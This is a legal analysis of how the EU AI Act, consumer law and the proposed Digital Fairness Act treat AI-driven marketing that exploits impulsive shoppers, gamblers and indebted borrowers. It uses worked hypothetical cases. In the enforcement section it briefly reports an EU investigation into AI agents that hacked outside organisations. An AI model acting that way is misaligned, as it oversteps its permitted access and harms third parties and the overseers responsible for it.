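Suppose Joan lives in the EU, is 35, and has no diagnosis and no debts. The vulnerability ban almost certainly doesn't protect her from the midnight countdown, because the impulsivity the shop exploits doesn't result from her age, a disability or her social or economic situation. Being tired at midnight, like being lonely, isn't specific to a group. She might have a case if she were 16, or if her late-night spending were a symptom of bipolar disorder.

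The manipulation ban is more promising, because the Commission says it may cover the exploitation of weaknesses that the vulnerability ban leaves out. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors, and gives personalised messages as an example. The midnight countdown fits this description well. Subliminal techniques include altering people's perception of time in a way that makes them impatient, but the countdown fits less well there because Joan can see the clock and it is accurate.

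Her main difficulty is showing significant harm. Buying one pair of shoes that she can return is not enough. Suppose the countdowns lead her to order 40 extra pairs a year at €60 each, and she returns 70% of them. She keeps 12 pairs, at an unplanned cost of €720. For someone with a steady income, this is annoying but probably not significant harm, though it might be if she needed the money for rent. The manipulation ban could therefore protect an impulsive shopper in principle, but only if the countdowns were likely to cause her significant harm.

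### A gambler with a disorder

Suppose Sam, who chases his losses, lives in Dublin and has gambling disorder. The Commission doesn't mention gambling disorder when it discusses disability, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as one. A psychiatric condition that lasts for years and causes someone to lose a job or a marriage seems to fit the definition, but a milder gambling problem might not. The disorder would also have to make Sam susceptible to the bonus bet, which is plausible because chasing losses is a classic symptom.

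The bookmaker could reply that its model selects customers because they are profitable, not because they are sick. The Commission accepts a similar defence for systems that disproportionately affect poor people because of biased training data, which it doesn't automatically consider exploitation. But the defence fails if the company targets a trait that closely matches poverty. It also fails if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to cause them significant harm, but does nothing about it. If courts apply the same reasoning to disability, a bookmaker that sends bonuses to customers it has marked as chasing losses will have trouble defending itself.

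Harm is easier to show for Sam than for Joan. If a €50 bonus regularly leads him to lose €600, he could soon be in serious financial trouble. The judge in Luke Ashton's case held that Betfair had a duty of care only if a psychiatric injury was foreseeable. Under the AI Act, likely financial harm can be enough, so a regulator could act sooner.

The bans cover only AI systems, so they don't apply when a VIP host personally decides to text Sam about a bonus. A machine-learning model that selects which customers the host texts probably does count as an AI system.

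If a court decided that gambling disorder was not a disability, the manipulation ban could still apply, but the regulator would also have to show that the bonus appreciably impaired Sam's ability to make an informed decision. The bookmaker would say that Sam knew what a bonus bet was. The regulator could answer that the ban also covers influence that people are aware of but can't resist.

### A borrower in heavy debt

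Marta owes €15,000 and is behind on her rent. She sees an ad for a €1,000 loan at 10% interest a month. If she takes it and repays nothing for a year, she will owe about €3,100. The lender's model selected her for the ad because people who have missed payments often accept such loans.

Marta has the strongest case of the three under the vulnerability ban. Over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation, her desperation makes her more likely to accept, and the loan could do her serious harm. The ad also closely resembles the Commission's example of predatory financial products.

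Whether the ban applies depends largely on the loan, however. The Commission's banking example suggests that the same model could lawfully have offered Marta a cheaper loan to pay off her existing debts. The difficult cases are expensive but legal loans that sometimes help, for instance by paying for a car repair that lets the borrower keep a job. The Commission doesn't define "predatory", and it regards compliance with other laws as a sign of lawful persuasion.

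A randomised experiment could help to settle such cases, as with Sam's bonus. If indebted people who saw the ad were much further behind on their bills a year later than those who didn't, the lender could hardly claim that the ad had helped.

### Enforcement and complaints

For their first 18 months, the bans were in force without a working enforcement system. According to the European Commission's guidelines, penalties would be available from August 2025, but the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing the bans. In May 2026, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. According to the guidelines, people could already rely on the bans in national courts and ask for temporary injunctions.

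The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems. If Marta saw the loan ad on Facebook, the AI Office would supervise Meta's advertising system, and a national authority would supervise the lender's model.

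The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to inspect premises and order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. It could therefore run the kind of tests Strümke and colleagues proposed, which outsiders usually can't. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 staff, who will have many other rules to enforce.

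Individuals and organisations can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to report systems that the AI Office supervises. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. Users of the tool must identify themselves and describe the alleged violation in detail. Joan would struggle to give that detail, because she doesn't know that the shop chose midnight for her.

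The Commission's first formal cases under the Act will probably test its rules for general-purpose models, not its bans on manipulation and exploitation. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December.

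European consumer groups used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to complain about financial scam ads on platforms owned by Meta, TikTok and Google. Digital Watch's *Consumer groups file DSA complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* reports that they cited nearly 900 suspected fraudulent ads in 13 countries. The Digital Services Act was a sensible choice because a complaint that platforms fail to deal with fraud doesn't require proof that AI exploited a particular group.

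### Too narrow or too vague?

One criticism of the vulnerability ban is that it is too narrow to matter. It protects only the listed groups, although Zac and colleagues found that people in all groups are susceptible to dark patterns. The requirement of significant harm narrows it further. The Commission also says the bans should be read narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. The Commission could reply that the bans are meant for the worst practices, and that other laws apply to less serious ones. EU consumer law, for example, doesn't require significant harm.

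Another criticism is that the bans are too vague to follow. The Act doesn't define "vulnerabilities", "purposefully manipulative techniques" or "significant harm". *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says each case needs its own assessment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized", so a bookmaker that operates in several countries could get different answers about the same bonus. Some vagueness is useful, though, because companies could easily get round a precise rule, for example by setting countdowns to 16 minutes if the law banned those shorter than 15.

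The Commission could clarify the bans without changing the law, for example by saying whether gambling disorder counts as a disability. This would help Sam and his bookmaker. It would not help Joan, because the vulnerability ban doesn't cover impulsive adults and only new legislation could add them.

Such legislation seems unlikely soon. In the Commission's 2026 review, most participating member states saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had so little experience applying it. The Commission would consider a new ban only if a harmful practice fell outside the existing bans and other EU laws did not deal with it adequately. The case for protecting impulsive adults under the AI Act therefore depends partly on how well consumer law already protects them.

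## The impulsive shopper in European consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's main law against unfair selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers almost anything a business does to sell to consumers, with or without AI. It doesn't require significant harm, so a shop could break it by pressuring Joan into buying a single pair of shoes. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act, which would keep the substance of the old rules and add new ones on manipulative design, personalised advertising, personalised prices and addictive features.

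### The average consumer and the vulnerable group

The directive blacklists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people. It also bans misleading and aggressive practices, and a general clause covers other unfair practices. Under that clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill, care and good faith that people can reasonably expect from a trader, and also materially distorts consumers' behaviour. The distortion must make consumers appreciably less able to take an informed decision. The AI Act's manipulation ban has a similar requirement.

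The outcome of a case often depends on which consumer the court uses as its benchmark. Usually it is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, it is the average member of that group. Some clearly identifiable groups are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort only such a group's behaviour, the court judges the practice from that group's point of view. Goanta, a scholar of private law and technology, writes that the idea of vulnerability has traditionally helped the law to "see" the people who most need protection.

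In the invented uplift experiment, the countdown hardly affected patient shoppers but tripled purchases by impulsive ones. A court will therefore see a large distortion only if it pictures an impulsive shopper. But the exception for vulnerable groups doesn't mention impulsivity. The nearest word is credulity, which means believing things too readily, but Joan doesn't believe anything false about the shoes.

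### Undue influence

A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider the timing of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

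In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered contracts that customers of the telecoms company Orange Polska signed while a courier waited. The court held that the courier's presence alone did not make the practice aggressive. It could become aggressive if, for example, the courier said that customers who delayed would get worse terms. A countdown clock puts the same kind of pressure on Joan, though an app is easier to ignore than a person at the door.

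The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive applies the concept of undue influence to the use of personal data. In one of its examples, a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly. In another, a trader knows what a player has spent on games of chance and promotes similar products to exploit the player's tendency to spend on them. Sam's bonus bet would fit the second example well. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a regulator would still have to show that the trader had used a position of power to apply pressure.

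### Cognitive biases and the Compass Banca ruling

The Court of Justice's November 2024 ruling in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca made it harder for a shop to argue that a circumspect consumer would ignore a ten-minute clock.

Compass offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority thought presenting them together could make people believe they needed the insurance to get the loan. It wanted Compass to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. An Italian court then asked whether the law should still define the average consumer as someone who decides rationally, given research on the limits of people's reasoning.

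The Court of Justice kept the usual definition of the average consumer, but said that it allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. A regulator must still show that the practice would distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person in the particular circumstances, not just that a bias exists. The court held that selling the loan and the insurance together was not always unfair. If the authority found it unfair, it could require a reasonable gap between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive remedy would work equally well.

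The ruling helps with present bias, which affects careful people too. A regulator could run a randomised experiment to show that the countdown distorts their behaviour, and could propose a similar remedy, such as holding the discounted price until the morning. But the ruling helps less if only an unusual minority responds to the countdown, because the court was still discussing the average consumer.

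### A weakness found in one person's data

Strycharz and Duivenvoorde examined whether the directive protects people whose vulnerabilities firms exploit through personalised marketing, and found its standards difficult to apply. The exception for vulnerable groups is easier to apply when a company sells fake cures to people with an illness, because the group is obvious. But a shoe shop's software may detect that Joan gives in at midnight, another customer after an argument and a third on payday. These customers have little in common except that the software has detected when each is likely to buy.

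The rule on targeted groups may be more useful than the exception for vulnerable ones. It applies when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, regardless of the members' infirmity, age or credulity. If a shop chooses certain customers for a midnight countdown, a court could treat them as that group and ask how its average member responds. The shop's likely objection, that a group existing only in its software is not really a group, is weak if the shop has tested the countdown on these customers and knows how much more they buy.

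The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further by allowing the standard for highly personalised practices to be a single person who received the personalised message. This would suit Joan's case, but it raises a problem like the one that worried Lord Justice Warby in RTM's case, because a trader can't know every customer's private weaknesses. However, a shop that has predicted how Joan will react can hardly complain that her reaction was unforeseeable. The single-person standard would be much harsher on a shop that sends everyone the same newsletter and happens to upset one reader.

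Joan would also have difficulty proving her case, because she sees only her own messages and the shop holds the test results that would show why hers came at midnight.

### Should consumer law treat everyone as vulnerable?

If everyone is potentially vulnerable online, as Helberger and colleagues argue, a court applying the directive would start by looking at the shop's system, including the data it collects, the tests it runs and what it does with the results, rather than asking whether Joan belongs to an exceptional group. In a 2021 report for BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, Helberger and several co-authors also argued that the burden of proof should shift to firms in some circumstances, because only the firms know how their systems work.

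In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) call for a law under which exploiting digital vulnerability would breach professional diligence. They argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on keeping people engaged. Under their proposal, no one would need to decide whether impulsivity is like an infirmity, but a regulator would still need to distinguish exploiting a vulnerability from serving a customer. Otherwise, the midnight countdown and the boots recommendation would be equally open to challenge.

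The law firm Osborne Clarke objects that the existing standards are flexible enough, and that new ones would create confusion about which applies when. It also thinks it may be too early for a change, because recent reforms are still taking effect. *Compass Banca* supports the point about flexibility, since the court fitted cognitive biases into a definition nearly thirty years old. But flexible standards are hard to enforce. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, observes that existing law often already prohibits deceptive designs, but they spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups.

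CIPL, a data policy think tank with members from the technology industry, warns in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) that special rules for vulnerable people would be redundant and would harm privacy. The privacy objection is a good one against a rule that makes firms find out who is depressed or in debt in order to protect them. It is weaker against Helberger's approach, which forbids firms to exploit anyone, so they do not need to identify which customers are vulnerable.

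Shifting the burden of proof to every trader would be excessive. A bakery that emails its customers at four in the afternoon, when they are hungry, shouldn't have to commission an experiment. The burden could fall only on firms that use automated profiling to choose the time or content of their offers, since they usually already have relevant test results.

### The Digital Services Act's limits on advertising

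Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already forbids some personalised advertising outright. Online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces may not use profiling to target ads at users whom they know, with reasonable certainty, to be minors. They also may not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. An ordinary online shop that sells only its own shoes isn't a platform, so these limits don't apply to it.

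The ban on using sensitive data to target adverts on platforms should cover a segment of people prone to depression. A segment of people who feel that they "get a raw deal out of life" is probably lawful, because resentment isn't a health condition. Targeting impulsive people is usually lawful too, although impulsivity may count as health data when it is a symptom, as RTM argued about the gambling records that Sky Betting held on him. A habit of buying shoes at midnight doesn't reveal an illness, even though the Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive when they reveal sensitive information only indirectly.

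Outsiders also find it hard to check how platforms protect their users. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the Digital Services Act has so far not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from causing harm.

### The new test of vulnerability

The Digital Fairness Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write the 2005 directive into its own law. According to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive's general clause, bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and blacklist would carry over.

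The definition of vulnerable consumers would change, however. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The wording on misfortune or circumstance comes from the directive's rules on aggressive practices. The table shows how the old and new definitions might plausibly apply to six customers.

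| Customer | Wording of 2005 | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Is 15 years old | Covered | Covered |
| Has bipolar disorder | Covered | Probably covered, as a disability |
| Lost a husband last month | Not listed | Covered if grief impairs her judgement |
| Is about to lose a home through debt | Not listed | Probably covered |
| Is tired at midnight | Not listed | Almost certainly not serious enough |
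| Is impulsive but otherwise well | Not listed | Probably not covered |

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal sees it as a step backwards, and remarks that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". In this view, exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states and adapt to them.

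The disagreement depends partly on what one compares the proposal with. The new text covers more than the 2005 list, but the Commission's guidance had already treated that list as examples and accepted that vulnerability depends on context. A court could reason that legislators considered temporary circumstances and chose to include only serious ones. The tired shopper would then have less protection than before, although the widow would have more.

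Some members of the European Parliament doubt that the law should distinguish average from vulnerable consumers online. The Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose told the Parliament's consumer protection committee that most people can be deceived online and that "we are all at risk" (quoted in Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

### Manipulative interfaces

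Article 10 would protect impulsive adults more than any other new rule. It would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has similar wording, but it covers only platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, such as an online shoe shop.

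The proposal also has a blacklist of ten deceptive designs. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) adds that the ban on dark patterns would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out. The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without new legislation. Another article would forbid traders to get round the new digital rules by any means, including interface design.

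The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that breaking one of these rules would be unfair in itself. A regulator that proved a breach of Article 10 therefore wouldn't also need to prove that the trader had fallen short of professional diligence.

But courts would have to interpret the word "manipulate", and theories of manipulation disagree about what it means. A shop that explains why a customer sees a countdown might escape the ban if a court follows Susser and colleagues, but the explanation might not be enough if the court follows Sunstein. Regulators could instead rely on the phrase about distorting economic behaviour, provided that courts don't read it so broadly that it covers an honest discount.

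### The advertising ban that the proposal left out

Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's two limits on advertising to traders that aren't platforms. A bookmaker that used gambling records to target customers like Sam could break the article if the records counted as health data. A lender that used missed payments to target Marta wouldn't break it, because data about debt, unlike health data, isn't classed as sensitive.

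EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, the study that accompanies a proposal, included a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 has no such ban. The omission is surprising because, according to the explanatory memorandum, the proposal responds to a political mandate that included tackling online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

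Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model". That would explain why the Commission didn't ban it altogether, but not why it left out a ban on the exploitative kind. The Commission might argue that Article 10 and the general clause already cover exploitative advertising. If they do, the ban in the impact assessment would have placed no extra burden on honest advertisers, and regulators would not have had to argue that those provisions apply.

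The ban's reach would have depended largely on the definition. If the ban had used the test in Article 5(3), it would have protected Marta and the widow but probably not Joan.

Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, think of themselves as losers or shop "like crazy". Article 12 would let advertisers keep using the last category, which is close to a label for impulsive shoppers. Meineck wants to ban all tracking and profiling for advertising but allow contextual advertising, such as ads for sports equipment in a fitness app. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, also criticises the Commission for leaving consumers unprotected against tracking and the trade in their data.

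A complete ban would be easy to understand and would stop the shop from learning when Joan gives in. It would also stop the shop from recommending boots based on her past purchases, and she may like those recommendations. The shop could still send the price alert, because it needs to know only which pair she saved. Contextual advertising would not solve every problem either, since an advertiser can guess that many people who look at shoes at midnight are tired.

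### Personalised prices

EU law already requires traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* explains. Article 13 would also forbid personalised prices if the trader used profiling in a way that was reasonably likely to cause harm, and knew "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. Meineck objects that traders could still charge other people more because they seem well off.

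The requirement of reasonable certainty may be a bigger problem than the exclusion of wealthy customers. Suppose a travel site learns that people who book a flight late at night for the next morning, without comparing fares, will pay an extra €40. Of 10,000 such customers, 3,000 are travelling to a funeral or a dying relative. If the site charges everyone the extra €40, it takes €120,000 from people in distress. Its managers might know this total almost exactly from a survey. But the chance that any particular customer is in distress is only 30%, which is too low to count as reasonable certainty.

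Neither Article 12 nor Article 13 would require traders to collect more personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy and partly answers CIPL's objection, but it also gives the travel site a reason not to ask why people are flying. The law could remove that incentive and still protect privacy by also covering traders who know that a personalised price falls heavily on vulnerable people as a group. The site could then comply by dropping the surcharge, without asking whether anyone is flying to a funeral.

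### Games and addictive features

Two articles deal with spending in games. Under Article 14, games that sell their own virtual currency would have to show what each item costs in real money. A sword priced at 800 gems feels cheaper than one priced at €9.99, and an impulsive player is unlikely to stop and convert the price. For minors, the currency would be off by default, and a parent would have to approve it.

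Article 15 covers loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what is inside. According to Meineck, companies would have to disclose the possible contents and the odds, let players switch loot boxes off, and stop selling them to minors. Companies also could not offer minors games that hold back the fun until the player pays.

Knowing the odds helps a player who thinks about them. If a €3 box has a 2% chance of containing a rare helmet, getting the helmet takes 50 boxes on average and costs €150. More than a third of players who buy 50 boxes will still not have it. A player who has just bought the 49th probably needs a way to stop more than this information. Meineck finds it strange that the proposal protects vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices but not from loot boxes. This does seem inconsistent, since a loot box can exploit poor impulse control at least as well as a price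 can. Before the proposal came out, BEUC had asked for a complete ban on paid loot boxes.

Article 17 concerns features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that count consecutive days of use, and certain interactions with AI. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal to protect children online, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The KIDS Act would ban such features for children, while adults would mainly get a way to switch them off.

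The proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision, even if the user pays nothing. A company whose companion app keeps users talking after they say goodbye could therefore no longer defend itself by saying that those users bought nothing.

The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, defended the choice by saying that many adults like features such as streaks for exercise or language learning, and that the option to switch them off must be "very visible". This defence is reasonable for streaks, which can help people stick to a plan they made earlier, but less convincing for autoplay, which more often leads people to abandon their plans.

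An off switch works best for people who foresee their own weakness. Someone who knows they will watch until two in the morning can turn off autoplay at dinner, but someone who is naive in Heidhues and Kőszegi's sense sees no need to. Suppose that one user in ten changes the default setting. Of a million users, 100,000 would be without autoplay if it were on by default. If it were off by default, 900,000 would be without it, and those who wanted it could turn it on in a few seconds. Even people who use the switch may turn autoplay back on when they are tempted. A better switch would turn features off immediately but make people wait until the next day to turn them back on.

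The Social Democrat Katarina Barley wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, fears a new "stupid cookie banner" and says that technology companies asked for this opt-out approach. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in. People who answer such consultations aren't typical users, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants.

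*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns that overly intrusive rules could push vulnerable users to get round them or move to less safe, unregulated services. This is a serious concern for gambling, where unlicensed sites are easy to find. It is less clear that people would move to unsafe services because they had to press "play" before the next video.

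### Fines and the state of the legislation

National authorities currently enforce consumer law. The reform would let the Commission investigate and punish infringements that affect much of the EU, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. When national authorities act together across borders, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a retailer that sells €1 billion of goods worldwide, including €50 million in the countries concerned, a national maximum of 4% would be €2 million, while the Commission's maximum would be €60 million. The larger fine would be much harder to treat as a business expense, but because it would apply only to widespread infringements, it would be unlikely to affect an ordinary local shop.

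The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year (about €30 per person in the EU), including the value of lost time. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the yearly financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion at least. Neither total shows how much of the harm falls on impulsive people.

In that document, published before the proposal, BEUC also asked the EU to update the definition of the average consumer. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* (2025) had called for binding rules against addictive design, deceptive design and unfair personalisation. EDRi got a good part of what it wanted on deceptive design but much less on personalisation. Domínguez de Olazábal mainly complains that the proposal still relies on people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test.

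Before the proposal came out, CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, accepted in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention, but called for "getting the balance right". The Commission's text already goes some way towards this, because it does not require firms to identify vulnerable people and leaves most personalised advertising aimed at adults unrestricted.

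The proposal is not yet law. As of early December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not taken positions on it, and both could change it. Parliament could, for example, restore the missing advertising ban or make addictive features opt-in. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so even if the two institutions agreed at the end of 2027, the directive would still apply until about the end of 2028.

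### The midnight countdown under both laws

The current directive's blacklist doesn't cover the midnight countdown, because Joan really does lose the discount after ten minutes. It could apply if the shop gave her the same "last chance" every other night, because the deadline would become less true each time.

A regulator could argue that the countdown is aggressive because the shop's knowledge of when Joan gives in puts it in a position of power, and the clock puts pressure on her. The timing helps this argument, but Joan can close the app, and her tiredness is probably not grave enough to count as a circumstance that impairs her judgement. The general clause looks more promising. The regulator would argue that waiting for a customer's weakest moment breaches professional diligence, and would use the shop's own tests to show that the countdown distorts the behaviour of the people the shop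 picks. *Compass Banca* would help answer the claim that careful people are immune. Both arguments could succeed, but a cautious regulator might prefer to start with a case where the countdown is fake.

The regulator would have a better case under the Digital Fairness Act, because it could argue under Article 10 that the shop operates its app in a way that is likely to manipulate Joan. The word "operate" matters because nothing is wrong with the clock's design, and the complaint is about when the shop switches it on. The mass countdown has the same design without the timing, so it would be harder to challenge, though the regulator could still try to prove that it distorts consumers' behaviour. Article 12 wouldn't help the regulator in Joan's case, because she is an adult and her shopping habits aren't sensitive data. Article 13 wouldn't help either, since her personalised price is lower than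 usual and she probably isn't vulnerable under the new definition.

The shop might then move the countdown from the app to an email, which may not count as an online interface. The regulator would then have to rely on the general clause, or argue that the shop moved the countdown to get round Article 10. Meineck also complains that businesses would remain free to send unrequested advertising to people who have bought something from them. That would include Joan, who has bought dozens of pairs.

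Joan would be in a stronger position if the shop offered the setting that stops promotions after ten at night and she turned it on. If the app then asked her every evening whether she was sure, the shop would be repeatedly trying to make her reverse a decision, a practice on the new blacklist. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that she was vulnerable or had bought any shoes.
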